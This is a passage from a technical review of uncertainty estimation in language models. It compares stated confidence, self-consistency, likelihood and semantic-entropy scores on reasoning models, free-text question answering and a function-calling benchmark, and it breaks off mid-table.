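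Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, asked open models to name words from their definitions, and compared the models' stated confidence with scores computed from the models. Stated ratings from 0 to 100 predicted whether a model would name the word with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.59. The computed scores, which included P(True) and the entropy of 20 sampled answers, had AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.84. However, the ratings measured the model's confidence, before it tried to name the word, that it would recognise the word among four options, while P(True) measured its confidence in an answer it had already produced.

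### Reasoning models and repeated samples

Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps, called a trace, before they answer. Each extra sample takes much more computation than with an ordinary model, so a good confidence score from a single output is more valuable.

Del and colleagues tested three open reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, on 17 tasks. Three tasks were in mathematics, eight in science and related subjects, and six in the humanities and other fields. For each question, they generated ten samples, each with a trace, an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100. To estimate performance with K samples, they repeatedly drew K of the ten at random and averaged the resulting AUROCs.

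With several samples, the answer they graded was the most common one. They compared its self-consistency, SC, with its average stated confidence, VC, taken over the samples that gave this answer. They also tested the mean of the two:

combined score = 0.5 × SC + 0.5 × VC

| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
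| Self-consistency | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Stated confidence, averaged | 2 | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Self-consistency | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence, averaged | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

With the same number of samples, stated confidence beats self-consistency on average in all three fields. But a single stated confidence does not beat self-consistency over eight samples in any of them. On the 17 individual tasks, eight-sample self-consistency wins 13 and ties one. The single stated confidence wins on business, computer science and one of the three maths sets.

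On some tasks, self-consistency beats averaged stated confidence with the same number of samples, which reverses the average result. On law, with 1,101 questions and eight samples, self-consistency scored 0.668 and averaged stated confidence scored 0.594. Self-consistency with only two samples (0.614) also beat a single stated confidence (0.574). On physics and engineering, self-consistency led with eight samples by less than 0.01.

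The other clear exception is AIME, a set of 60 competition problems, where the scores with eight samples were 0.900 for self-consistency and 0.817 for stated confidence. This result is fragile because gpt-oss-20b answered about 98% of the problems correctly with eight samples, so its AUROC depends on roughly one wrong answer. For DeepSeek-R1-8B, which made the most mistakes, stated confidence scored higher, at 0.952 compared with 0.897 for self-consistency.

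The choice of confidence prompt may also have worsened the performance of stated confidence in mathematics. The prompt in the main experiment told models to focus on their sense of certainty without solving the problem again. In a separate test, a plain request for a confidence number raised the maths AUROC from 0.694 to 0.732, still well below the 0.794 for self-consistency with eight samples.

The combined score gained far more from a second sample than either signal did alone. Two samples can only agree or disagree, so self-consistency has just two values and leaves many ties, which stated confidence can break. If the samples agree on two questions, with average confidences of 95% and 60%, the combined scores are 0.975 and 0.80. If they disagree, the score can't exceed 0.75, even if stated confidence is 100%. Since stated confidence is seldom below 50%, agreeing samples seldom score below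 0.75, so in practice the combined score ranks questions by agreement first and by stated confidence second.

The exact weights hardly mattered. Any mixture that included both signals gave nearly the same AUROC. The correlation between the signals was lowest with few samples and in mathematics, which is also where combining them helped most. Six further samples added 0.042 in mathematics and about 0.02 in the other fields, so most of the benefit came from the second sample. (Researchers have combined confidence and agreement in other ways too.)

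### Can one trace replace several samples?

Del and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model may generate and reject several candidate answers during a long trace. If its final confidence reflects those alternatives, one trace may reveal uncertainty that would take several samples to detect in an ordinary model.

Some evidence suggests that self-consistency has less of an advantage over stated confidence when models reason at length. In Nan and colleagues' tests of Llama 3 8B, which writes much shorter reasoning than the three reasoning models, self-consistency beat stated confidence by 0.255 on GSM8K. For the three reasoning models, eight-sample self-consistency beat a single stated confidence on the same dataset by only 0.02. Del and colleagues also ran gpt-oss-20b with high and low reasoning effort and compared the scores at equal token budgets. Self-consistency was markedly weaker with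 long reasoning, while stated confidence still performed well.

However, long reasoning could also weaken self-consistency by leading the model to the same final answer every time, even when that answer is wrong. With eight samples, Qwen3-30B-A3B got 95.7% of GSM8K right, but its self-consistency had an AUROC of only 0.597, so its wrong answers must often have had about as much agreement as its right ones. Such agreement would make extra samples less useful without making the first trace more informative.

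The gain from combining signals is harder to reconcile with the proposed explanation. If the first trace had already revealed the alternatives and the stated confidence reflected them, a second sample should have added little. But compared with a single stated confidence, using two samples and both signals raised AUROC by 0.129 in mathematics and by 0.064 in each of the other fields. Del and colleagues conclude that the signals remain strongly complementary after long reasoning.

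They also had a model read complete traces and judge confidence from signs of doubt, such as hedging and self-correction. This was the weakest of six ways to obtain a confidence score, with AUROCs of 0.676 to 0.720. The result doesn't rule out the explanation, because showing doubt is different from considering alternatives. A direct test, which the study didn't run, would count the answers each trace considers and check whether they match the answers other samples give.

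A high stated confidence may partly indicate that a model has settled on an answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gave models a later choice between committing to an answer and abstaining. Stated confidence was more closely related to that choice than to whether the answer was correct, including in reasoning models.

### Likelihood over a reasoning trace

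Del and colleagues did not test sequence likelihood, so we can't tell from their results whether stated confidence is the best single-sample score for reasoning models. Likelihood is also hard to apply to reasoning models because it isn't clear which tokens to include.

A likelihood score over the whole trace mostly measures length and wording. A 5,000-token trace whose tokens typically have probability 0.9 has a negative log-likelihood of about 527 nats. Making it 10% longer adds 53 nats, whereas lowering the probability of a one-token answer from 0.95 to 0.5 adds only 0.64 nats. Even with the shorter reasoning of ordinary models, G-NLL did little better than guessing on GSM-Hard in Duan and colleagues' tests, with AUROCs of 0.520 and 0.507. Perplexity did slightly better, at 0.567 and 0.580. The likelihood score of 0.838 on GSM8K in the earlier table came from a prompt that asked for a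 short final answer.

Scoring only the final answer creates a different problem, because the trace has usually stated that answer already, so its probability is close to 1. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found this effect in models that process images and text. The more often an answer appeared in the trace, the higher its probability became, but the increase reflected agreement with the trace rather than a better chance of being right.

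The probability of an answer a to a question x, before the model has chosen a particular line of reasoning, is a sum over all possible traces r:

p(a | x) = Σ p(r | x) × p(a | x, r)

Suppose 60% of a model's traces lead to 12 and 40% lead to 15, and each trace makes its conclusion almost certain. The probability of "12" is then about 0.99 after a trace that leads to it, but about 0.6 before any trace. Estimating the second figure requires several traces. Because each trace makes its answer almost certain, the estimate is the share of samples that end in that answer, which for the most common answer is self-consistency.

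Researchers are therefore looking for more informative parts of the trace. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that traces lack clear boundaries between steps and that confidence shifts within them. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) focuses on the least probable tokens because many of the others are generic, but averaging the log-probabilities of all tokens gave almost the same final rankings, with a correlation of 0.983. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) follows token uncertainty through the whole trace. Uncertainty falls in both right and wrong traces, and their values overlap, but the shape of the curve strongly predicts whether the final answer is correct in maths and logic tasks.

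## Comparisons on free-text question answering

Researchers comparing single-sample and multi-sample uncertainty estimation on free-text questions have reached different conclusions about which works better. In the most direct test, estimates from one greedy answer were slightly better than estimates from ten samples. In another, sampling scored about 0.2 AUROC higher on two models but 0.09 lower on a third.

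### A narrow lead for the greedy answer

Aichberger and colleagues compared G-NLL with five scores computed from ten samples: predictive entropy and semantic entropy, each with and without length normalisation, and discrete semantic entropy. They used the pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Falcon Mamba 7B, which is a state-space model rather than a transformer. The questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SVAMP. Each model answered every question once with a short phrase and once with a full sentence. The researchers graded the phrases both by word overlap and with a language model as judge, and the sentences with the judge only. This gave three settings for each of the six models, or 18 in total, with results averaged over the three question sets.

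The design gave the sampling scores some advantage, because the researchers tuned the sampling temperature for each dataset on separate questions, while G-NLL has nothing to tune. G-NLL still had the highest average AUROC, 0.721, against 0.707 for discrete semantic entropy, the best of the five sampling scores. G-NLL beat the best sampling score for that setting in 13 of the 18 settings, though only five of these leads were statistically significant.

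All five losses came from two sources. On the instruction-tuned 70B model, G-NLL trailed the best sampling score by 0.007 and 0.010 on short phrases and by 0.038 on full sentences. On full sentences from the two Falcon Mamba models, it trailed by 0.012 and 0.014. Averaging the results over the three models at each training stage shows where the overall lead comes from:

| Training | Answers and grading | Discrete semantic entropy | G-NLL |
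|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | Phrases, word overlap | 0.808 | 0.829 |
| Pre-trained | Phrases, judge | 0.717 | 0.726 |
| Pre-trained | Sentences, judge | 0.598 | 0.637 |
| Instruction-tuned | Phrases, word overlap | 0.806 | 0.823 |
| Instruction-tuned | Phrases, judge | 0.701 | 0.713 |
| Instruction-tuned | Sentences, judge | 0.613 | 0.597 |

G-NLL leads on short phrases at both stages, but on full sentences it leads only for pre-trained models. In the last row, which is the closest to how people use chatbots, sampling is slightly better, but neither score is very useful because both AUROCs are about 0.6.

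The results also depend on the question set. G-NLL beat every sampling score in 14 of 18 comparisons on TriviaQA and 11 of 18 on SVAMP, but in only 6 of 18 on Natural Questions, where it lost 11 and tied one. Xiong and colleagues (2024) earlier tested six models on six datasets and found that multi-sample scores were at most 0.02 ahead in 65% of settings and had a clear advantage only on questions that test knowledge. The Natural Questions results fit that pattern, but TriviaQA also tests knowledge, so the type of question can't be the whole explanation.

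G-NLL has only a tiny advantage for deciding which answers to withhold. When the system withheld the least certain 20% of answers, average accuracy on the rest was 72.9% with G-NLL and 72.0% with length-normalised predictive entropy, the best sampling score by this measure. The main argument for G-NLL is therefore that it takes less computation, since it needs one output where the alternatives need the greedy answer plus ten samples. Vashurin and colleagues' conclusion from the LM-Polygraph benchmark, mentioned earlier, supports the same argument.

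### Large wins for sampling on some models

Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, tested 16 scores on models that answered directly, without writing out any reasoning. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.2 1B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.769 and sequence likelihood only 0.618. The other models they tested on TriviaQA do not all follow this pattern:

| Model | Sequence likelihood | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Pairwise dissimilarity |
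|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.618 | 0.628 | 0.769 | 0.814 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.597 | 0.606 | 0.814 | 0.836 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.676 | 0.710 | 0.699 | 0.699 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.847 | 0.821 | 0.753 | 0.757 |

Pairwise dissimilarity, one of Lin and colleagues' scores, is the average difference in meaning between all pairs of samples. It outperforms sequence likelihood by about 0.2 on the Llama models, roughly matches it on the smaller Qwen model, and underperforms it by 0.09 on the larger Qwen model.

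The low figures for likelihood on the Llama models are hard to reconcile with other results. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* reports an AUROC of 0.841 for sequence likelihood on TriviaQA with the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, where Ou and colleagues got 0.597.

The calibration results suggest a reason. For Llama 3.2 3B, Ou and colleagues report both an expected calibration error and a Brier score of 0.518 for sequence likelihood. Both measures equal the model's accuracy when a method gives every answer a confidence of zero, so the match suggests that nearly all the answers had likelihoods close to zero and that about 52% were right. Short answers to trivia questions seldom have such low likelihoods. The Llama models may have kept writing after they had answered, so that the likelihood mostly reflected the extra text. Perplexity would not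 solve this problem, because the extra tokens would also dominate the average.

The same thing seems to happen when a model reasons before it answers. When Qwen3 1.7B answered TriviaQA questions directly, sequence likelihood scored 0.023 below pairwise dissimilarity, and its calibration error and Brier score were far apart. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the two calibration measures were nearly equal, at 0.280 and 0.279, and sampling had a much larger advantage, with pairwise dissimilarity at 0.844 and likelihood at 0.692. On GSM8K, with reasoning, the scores were 0.884 and 0.708. These results fit the earlier point that the likelihood of a long text mostly measures its length and wording, but they are weaker evidence about short answers that end where they should.

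Ou and colleagues also compared the scores by their average over seven measures of ranking, calibration and selective prediction, on trivia, maths and code. Pairwise dissimilarity and a related estimate of the number of distinct meanings came first. Sequence likelihood came next, ahead of every other score that needs only one output and of semantic entropy.

The evaluation that found an AUROC of 0.841 for likelihood also tested sampling, using the average similarity among five samples as the score. The similarity score had an AUROC of 0.793 on TriviaQA. On SQuAD, its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.836 for likelihood. These comparisons are uneven because the two scores came from separate runs. On TriviaQA, 61% of answers were correct in the likelihood run and 51% in the similarity run.

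The same evaluation allows a fairer comparison between plain likelihood and CoCoA, a score that multiplies the answer's negative log-likelihood by its average dissimilarity to ten samples. Both methods score the same kind of answer, and the answers are nearly equally accurate. For this model, adding the samples barely changed the AUROC on factual questions, raising it from 0.836 to 0.844 on SQuAD and leaving it at 0.841 on TriviaQA, but lowered it on maths, from 0.838 to 0.786 on GSM8K.

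### Differences between models

The 539 single-answer questions in *Why Don't You Know?* allow a cleaner comparison between models, since every model received the same prompt, which asked for one short sentence. On average over the five models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.791 and sequence likelihood 0.776. The individual results vary more:

| Model | Wrong answers | Sequence likelihood | Semantic entropy | Semantic density |
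|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 169 | 0.796 | 0.807 | 0.872 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 167 | 0.778 | 0.804 | 0.799 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 190 | 0.772 | 0.767 | 0.750 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62 | 0.812 | 0.847 | 0.882 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 | 0.722 | 0.731 | 0.794 |

Semantic density measures how much of the probability found by sampling lies close in meaning to the greedy answer. Let p_g be the length-normalised likelihood of the greedy answer, pᵢ that of each distinct sample, and kᵢ a weight that runs from 1 for the same meaning to 0 for a contradiction. The score is

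SD = (p_g + Σ pᵢkᵢ) / (p_g + Σ pᵢ).

If the greedy answer "Paris" has a normalised likelihood of 0.6, "It's Paris" has 0.5 and "Lyon" has 0.3, semantic density is (0.6 + 0.5) / 1.4, or 0.79. Unlike semantic entropy, which measures the spread of all the answers, semantic density scores the answer the system returns.

Semantic density beats likelihood by about 0.07 on both Llama models and on GPT-4.1, but loses by 0.02 on Qwen. The GPT-4.1 figures are based on only 28 errors, so they could easily be off by 0.05. As in Ou and colleagues' tests, sampling does well on Llama models and poorly on the larger Qwen model, although the two sets of tests used different generations of both model families.

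Answer length may be part of the reason. Of the five models, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the longest answers on average and Qwen the shortest. Longer sentences can be worded in more ways, so comparing meanings should help more when answers are long. Five models are too few to separate the effect of length from their other differences. Length also doesn't explain the results for Aichberger and colleagues' pre-trained Llama models, for which likelihood had its largest leads on full sentences.

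When questions have several correct answers, both approaches can fail badly on a knowledgeable model. For Llama 3.3 70B, PRR fell from 0.707 to 0.206 for sequence likelihood and from 0.743 to 0.237 for semantic entropy. The researchers suggest that small models may know only one valid answer and return it every time, whereas larger models may know several and split probability among them.

For newer models that do not expose their token probabilities, the practical comparison is between sampling and stated confidence. On the single-answer questions, the best sampling score had a PRR of 0.745 for GPT-5.4 and 0.623 for GPT-5.6, compared with 0.625 and 0.478 for stated confidence. Sampling is therefore still worth the extra computation on these models if the questions are clear. However, a different sampling score was best for each model, and a developer would not know in advance which to choose.

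### How test design can decide the winner

In Aichberger and colleagues' data, whether sampling does better depends on which single-sample score it is compared with. They also tested a length-normalised G-NLL, which ranks answers as perplexity does. Its AUROC averages 0.691 over the 18 settings, below both length-normalised semantic entropy (0.703) and discrete semantic entropy (0.707). It beats the best sampling score in 6 settings, compared with 13 for plain G-NLL. An experimenter who tested perplexity but not plain likelihood would have concluded from the same answers that sampling is better. Several earlier papers on sampling left out plain likelihood in this way.

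The choice of sampling scores can also favor sequence likelihood. Aichberger and colleagues included only entropies, to compare measures that follow from different scoring rules. They did not test pairwise dissimilarity, which beat semantic entropy by 0.045 on Llama 3.2 1B, or semantic density, which beat it by 0.028 on average in *Why Don't You Know?*. G-NLL only narrowly beat the entropies, and might not beat these scores. However, not every similarity score would have been harder to beat than the entropies. In *Why Don't You Know?*, the average dissimilarity between the greedy answer and the samples had an AUROC of only 0.740, below that of sequence likelihood.

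Correctness labels can also favour one side. When Aichberger and colleagues graded the same short-phrase answers by two methods, G-NLL led the best sampling score by an average of 0.013 with word overlap and 0.005 with a language model as judge. The smaller lead under the judge is consistent with the length bias that Santilli and colleagues found in word overlap. That bias does not explain all of G-NLL's lead, since some of it remains under the judge.

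Judges make mistakes too, but random mistakes have a different effect. Let A be the AUROC with perfect labels, α the share of answers labelled right that are really wrong, and β the share labelled wrong that are really right. If the mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty score, the measured AUROC is

0.5 + (A − 0.5)(1 − α − β).

For example, a score with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to have an AUROC of 0.68 if α is 0.1 and β is 0.3. Every score's AUROC shrinks towards 0.5 by the same factor, so a true lead of 0.05 becomes 0.03. Random mistakes therefore make differences between scores harder to detect but do not reverse them on average. Only mistakes correlated with a score, for example because both depend on length, can systematically favour the wrong method.

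Label noise may explain why all the scores did so poorly on Aichberger and colleagues' full sentences. In a separate analysis, they graded answers with a second judge, an instruction-tuned model. For sentences from the instruction-tuned 70B model, accuracy on the 80% of answers that were most certain by G-NLL was 71.5% according to the first judge and 85.1% according to the second, so at least one judge must have mislabelled many answers. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of only 0.574 in this test, compared with 0.790 in the work of Farquhar and colleagues, whose procedure for full sentences the test followed.

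The labels in *Why Don't You Know?* seem more reliable, since those from its judge, GPT-5, matched a human annotator's labels on 98% of 150 sampled single-answer responses. AUROCs were also much higher, mostly between 0.72 and 0.88, although the questions and models differed. Semantic entropy led likelihood by 0.015 in that test, so better labels do not seem to favour likelihood in particular.

These results give no general reason to draw ten samples when the answers are short phrases and token probabilities are available. The case for sampling is stronger when the answers are sentences or follow written reasoning, but the benefit still depends heavily on the model. It therefore makes sense for developers to test both approaches on their own questions, with plain likelihood among the baselines.

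### Errors that every sample repeats

Likelihood and agreement between samples are both high when a model repeats a firmly learned falsehood. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* lists this as a weakness of sampling but does not measure how often it happens.

Kuhn and colleagues counted the distinct meanings among ten samples from a 30-billion-parameter model on CoQA. When the model was wrong, the samples had 1.77 different meanings on average. Every set of samples has at least one meaning, so at most 77% of these sets can have had two or more, and all ten samples must have meant the same thing for at least 23% of the wrong answers. By the same reasoning, all ten agreed in meaning for at least 73% of the right answers.

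Unanimous errors limit what any score based only on agreement can achieve. Let r be the share of wrong answers with unanimous samples and c the share of right answers with unanimous samples. A unanimous wrong answer ties with the unanimous right ones and ranks as more certain than all the others, so the AUROC cannot exceed

1 − r + rc/2.

With r = 0.23 and c = 0.73, the ceiling is 0.85. It would be 0.67 if r were 0.6 and c were 0.9. Drawing more samples helps only if some of them differ from the earlier ones.

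Larger models may more often repeat the same error across samples. Ou and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3, which is far larger than the other models in their study, through an interface that returned only text. On TriviaQA, the seven text-only scores had AUROCs between 0.479 and 0.582. Pairwise dissimilarity, which had reached 0.836 on Llama 3.2 3B, reached only 0.573. This is consistent with the model usually repeating its mistakes. On GSM8K, where an arithmetic slip can produce a different number each time, the same score reached 0.685.

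In principle, likelihood can distinguish between answers on which all the samples agree. An answer with a probability of 0.95 appears in all ten samples about 60% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.9999 nearly always does, so agreement often gives both the same score even though their likelihoods differ. This helps only if the model assigns slightly lower probabilities to the wrong answers it gives consistently than to the right ones. The TruthfulQA results described earlier are not encouraging for either approach, and the experiments differ too much to show which works better.

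Ambiguous questions provide a more direct comparison. *Why Don't You Know?* removed a key detail from each of the 539 single-answer questions, so that a model could not answer properly without asking what the user meant. A question about a particular building might become "When was that building constructed?" The highest rate of requests for clarification was 3.5%, and Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 never asked. Models tended to settle on one interpretation and answer it consistently. This makes both kinds of score misleading in the same way as repeating a false belief does, though the two behaviours are not quite the same.

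The researchers counted every such answer as an error and computed AUROC on the ambiguous and the single-answer questions together. For the three models that never asked for clarification, this pooled figure is a weighted average of two others: how well a score separates wrong answers from right ones, and how well it separates answers to ambiguous questions from right ones. The second can therefore be worked out from the published results. For sequence likelihood on Gemma, with 167 wrong answers and 539 ambiguous questions, it is

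(0.710 × 706 − 0.778 × 167) / 539 = 0.689.

| Model | Likelihood, wrong answers | Likelihood, ambiguous questions | Semantic entropy, wrong answers | Semantic entropy, ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.778 | 0.689 | 0.804 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.812 | 0.723 | 0.847 | 0.733 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.722 | 0.729 | 0.731 | 0.714 |

On Gemma and Llama, the ten-sample score and the single-likelihood score are both about 0.1 worse at flagging ambiguous questions than at flagging ordinary errors. On GPT-4.1 there is little difference, but the figures for ordinary errors are uncertain. On ambiguous questions, the two scores are within 0.025 of each other for all three models, so using ten samples detects ambiguity hardly any better than using one likelihood.

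Asking the model for its confidence sometimes works better than likelihood or semantic entropy. On the combined set of ambiguous and single-answer questions, stated confidence had a PRR of 0.528 for Qwen 2.5 14B, while likelihood and semantic entropy both had about 0.39. Stated confidence was also the best of the 16 methods for Llama 3.3 70B, and the best of the five text-only methods for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. However, it scored 0.305 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.424 for likelihood, and it came last for Llama 3.1 8B.

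## The function-calling benchmark

In a function call, a language model writes a short piece of code for other software to run. Suppose a user asks "What is 19/53?" and the prompt describes two functions, one that divides and one that adds. The correct call is `divide(numerator=19, denominator=53)`. But `divide(numerator=53, denominator=19)` is also valid code, so the software would run it without an error and return 2.79 instead of 0.36.

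A user can repeat a division, but some calls have effects that nobody can undo. Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues (2026), in *The "I Don't Know" Filter*, mention mistaken calls that offered airfares at forbidden discounts and bought eggs at exorbitant prices. They propose a score that adds one point for a right call, subtracts one for a wrong call, and leaves abstentions neutral. Under this rule, a call is worth executing if its probability p of being right is above 1/2. If a wrong call costs c times as much as a right call gains, the condition becomes

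p > c / (1 + c),

which is 0.95 for c = 19. The more damage a wrong call can do, the more certain a model should be before the software acts.

### Tasks and grading

Ye and colleagues tested whether uncertainty scores can identify incorrect function calls. They used five tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025).

| Task | Functions offered | Calls needed | Example |
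|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | One | One | Find the area of a triangle |
| Multiple | Several | One | Choose between a triangle function and a circle function |
| Parallel | One | Several | Play two artists for different lengths of time |
| Parallel-multiple | Several | Several | List events in French history and value two Rodin sculptures |
| Irrelevance | One that doesn't fit | None | Find the area of a triangle with only a body-mass-index calculator |

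The first four tasks contain 1,000 requests in total, and the irrelevance task has 240. Eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters answered the requests: four Qwen models, three Gemma models and Ministral 8B. The experiment graded each model's greedy call and used ten samples at a temperature of 1 for the multi-sample scores.

A program graded the calls by comparing their abstract syntax trees (ASTs), which represent the parsed structure of code, with those of reference answers. Writing the denominator before the numerator doesn't change the grade, because both versions pass the same values to the same function. According to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), the leaderboard's check tolerates differences in formatting but is strict about data types. *Notation Matters* (2026) notes that the check is also deterministic, which avoids the cost and variability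 of a language-model judge. Grading therefore complicates comparisons much less here than it does on free text.

Ye and colleagues left out calls that the parser couldn't read, since software couldn't execute them either. These made up 3.4% of the outputs on average, but about 17% for Gemma 3 4B. Counting them as errors hardly changed the ranking of the scores (the rank correlation was 0.94), and G-NLL's position relative to the entropies stayed the same.

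The researchers handled the irrelevance task differently because a correct refusal contains no call to score. They kept only the requests on which a model made a call, which is always an error in this task. Qwen2.5 0.5B made a call on 215 of the 240 requests and Qwen3 4B on 37. The researchers then mixed these errors with answerable requests, because computing AUROC requires both correct and incorrect calls.

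### One threshold for mixed requests

An assistant that can call functions receives all these kinds of request mixed together. Its developer usually can't tell in advance whether a request needs one call or three, so a single uncertainty threshold has to work for all of them. Ye and colleagues therefore also pooled the tasks.

Pooling the tasks has different effects on the scores' prediction-rejection ratios (PRRs), computed here for rejecting up to half the calls. The average negative log-likelihood per token had a PRR of 0.38 to 0.47 on the four answerable tasks, but 0.36 on the pool. Output length's PRR rose from at most 0.16 on any one task to 0.19 on the pool. G-NLL had a PRR of 0.46 on the pool, within its range on the separate tasks.

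A likely reason is that requests for several calls produce longer outputs and more errors. Average accuracy was about 92% on simple requests and 79% on parallel-multiple ones. Dividing by length therefore removes useful information, as it does with maths problems. G-NLL keeps that information but also measures much more than length, since its AUROC on the pool is far higher than that of length alone.

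### Results on the pooled tasks

These are the AUROCs on the four answerable tasks together, averaged over the eight models:

| Score | Outputs used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| G-NLL | 1 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy, exact match | 10 | 0.72 |
| Self-consistency, exact match | 10 | 0.72 |
| Predictive entropy | 10 | 0.68 |
| P(True) | 11 | 0.68 |
| Output length | 1 | 0.61 |

"Exact match" counts two samples as the same only if their text is identical. Discrete semantic entropy, which ignores token probabilities, also reached 0.72, so weighting the groups by likelihood brought no improvement, much as in earlier tests on free text.

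The result for predictive entropy is partly due to Ye and colleagues dividing each sample's log-likelihood by its length. G-NLL leads predictive entropy by 0.08, but it also leads its own length-normalised version, which scored 0.71, by 0.05. Predictive entropy without normalisation might have done better on a pool of short and long calls, but they didn't test it.

P(True) was a multi-sample score in this test. The prompt contained the request, the available functions, the greedy call and all ten samples, presented as "brainstormed ideas". It also included two worked examples, a right and a wrong answer to the 19/53 question. The model then judged whether the greedy call was correct. This version takes more compute than semantic entropy because it needs an extra pass after the sampling. Its low AUROC is not evidence about the version that shows the model only its own answer.

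### How firm is G-NLL's lead?

The best sampling score was a version of semantic entropy that groups calls by AST instead of exact text. It reached an AUROC of 0.74 on the pool, reducing G-NLL's lead to 0.02. Ye and colleagues tested this lead with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the eight models' differences in AUROC by size and checks whether the positive and negative differences are too unbalanced to be chance.

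| Requests | G-NLL | Semantic entropy, AST | Median lead of G-NLL | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.023 | 0.383 |
| Multiple | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.006 | 0.641 |
| Parallel | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.033 | 0.312 |
| Parallel-multiple | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.032 | 0.461 |
| All four | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.021 | 0.312 |
| Simple and irrelevance | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.061 | 0.008 |
| All five | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.040 | 0.039 |

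The lead is significant at the 0.05 level only on the two sets with irrelevant functions. Three other combinations of answerable tasks gave median leads of 0.018 or 0.019, with p-values of 0.383 or higher.

With eight models there are 2⁸ = 256 patterns of wins and losses, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/256, or 0.008. The p-value was this low on simple requests mixed with irrelevant ones, which means that G-NLL won on every model. The p-value of 0.039 on all five tasks implies that semantic entropy won on one or two models, by some of the smallest margins.

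A test on eight models can easily miss a real difference of 0.02, so the high p-values don't prove that the two scores are equally good. The median favours G-NLL on all ten sets, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the sets are overlapping combinations of the same requests. The models aren't fully independent either, as seven of them come from two families. A strict correction for running ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005, which is impossible with only eight models.

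On answerable requests, ten samples gave no clear advantage over one greedy output, but the benchmark does not show that they were worse. A higher temperature or more samples can close the remaining gap. Ten samples were clearly worse only when some requests had no suitable function.

### Calls that no function fits

In *T-Lens*, Malagnino, Liang and colleagues (2026) also tested both scores on irrelevant functions, with less encouraging results. They used 14 configurations of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, eight of which reasoned before answering. They set a threshold for each score on separate data, aiming to block no more than 5% of calls on requests that did need a function.

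| Score | Unsuitable calls stopped | Necessary calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| G-NLL | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| Semantic entropy, AST, five samples | 20.6% | 3.7% |
| P(True) | 39.1% | 5.6% |

G-NLL stopped slightly more unsuitable calls than semantic entropy but also blocked more necessary ones, so neither is clearly ahead. Both missed more than three quarters of the unsuitable calls. This is consistent with Ye and colleagues' AUROCs of about 0.8, because AUROC averages over all thresholds and this test used a strict one. The tests also classify calls differently. Malagnino and colleagues count a call with the wrong arguments as necessary if the request needed a function, so flagging it doesn't count as a success.

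P(True) did much better here than in Ye and colleagues' benchmark. The models, grading and use of samples all differed, so the reason isn't clear. Still, the result makes it hard to dismiss self-assessment for function calls.

In one example from Malagnino and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B received the triangle request with only a body-mass-index calculator available. It called the calculator and passed the triangle's height as a person's height. The call's token entropy was higher than that of 89% of necessary calls, but still below the threshold. Malagnino and colleagues argue that a model can be confident that it needs a function without detecting that the available one is unsuitable. Their method therefore also checks the model's internal activity for signs of a poor fit. At the same 5% target, it blocked 56.4% of unsuitable calls and 6.3% of necessary ones.

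### Calibration

G-NLL ranked calls best, but its likelihoods were not the most accurate probabilities. Ye and colleagues measured calibration with a smoothed version of the expected calibration error, which avoids sorting outputs into bins. On the four answerable tasks, the probability of the least likely token was the best calibrated of the scores they compared, with an error of 0.075. The sequence likelihood had an error of 0.147, and the per-token average had the largest error.

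Much of this follows from how the scores are calculated. In a 30-token call with one token at a probability of 0.8, two at 0.9 and the rest at 0.995, the product of the probabilities is 0.57, the minimum is 0.80 and the per-token (geometric) average is 0.98. The product can never exceed the minimum, which can never exceed the average. In the benchmark, the average token had a probability of 0.97 but fewer than 90% of the calls were right, so the average was overconfident. The product was mostly too low, and the minimum was slightly underconfident.

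A developer can correct G-NLL's probabilities with labelled examples, because accuracy rises fairly steadily with likelihood. Accuracy doesn't rise steadily with P(True). Calls with a P(True) of about 0.2 were right roughly 75% of the time, those at 0.5 about 63%, and those at 0.8 about 90%, after which accuracy fell again. No increasing function can turn such a score into accurate probabilities. Ye and colleagues couldn't assess the calibration of the entropies, because entropies aren't probabilities. They didn't report calibration for self-consistency, though the share of samples that agree could serve as a probability.

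### What abstaining gains

To measure the practical benefit, Ye and colleagues withheld the 30% of calls with the highest uncertainty. They scored uncertainty with a variant of G-NLL that counts only the tokens that decide a call's content.

| Requests | Accuracy on all calls | Accuracy after withholding 30% |
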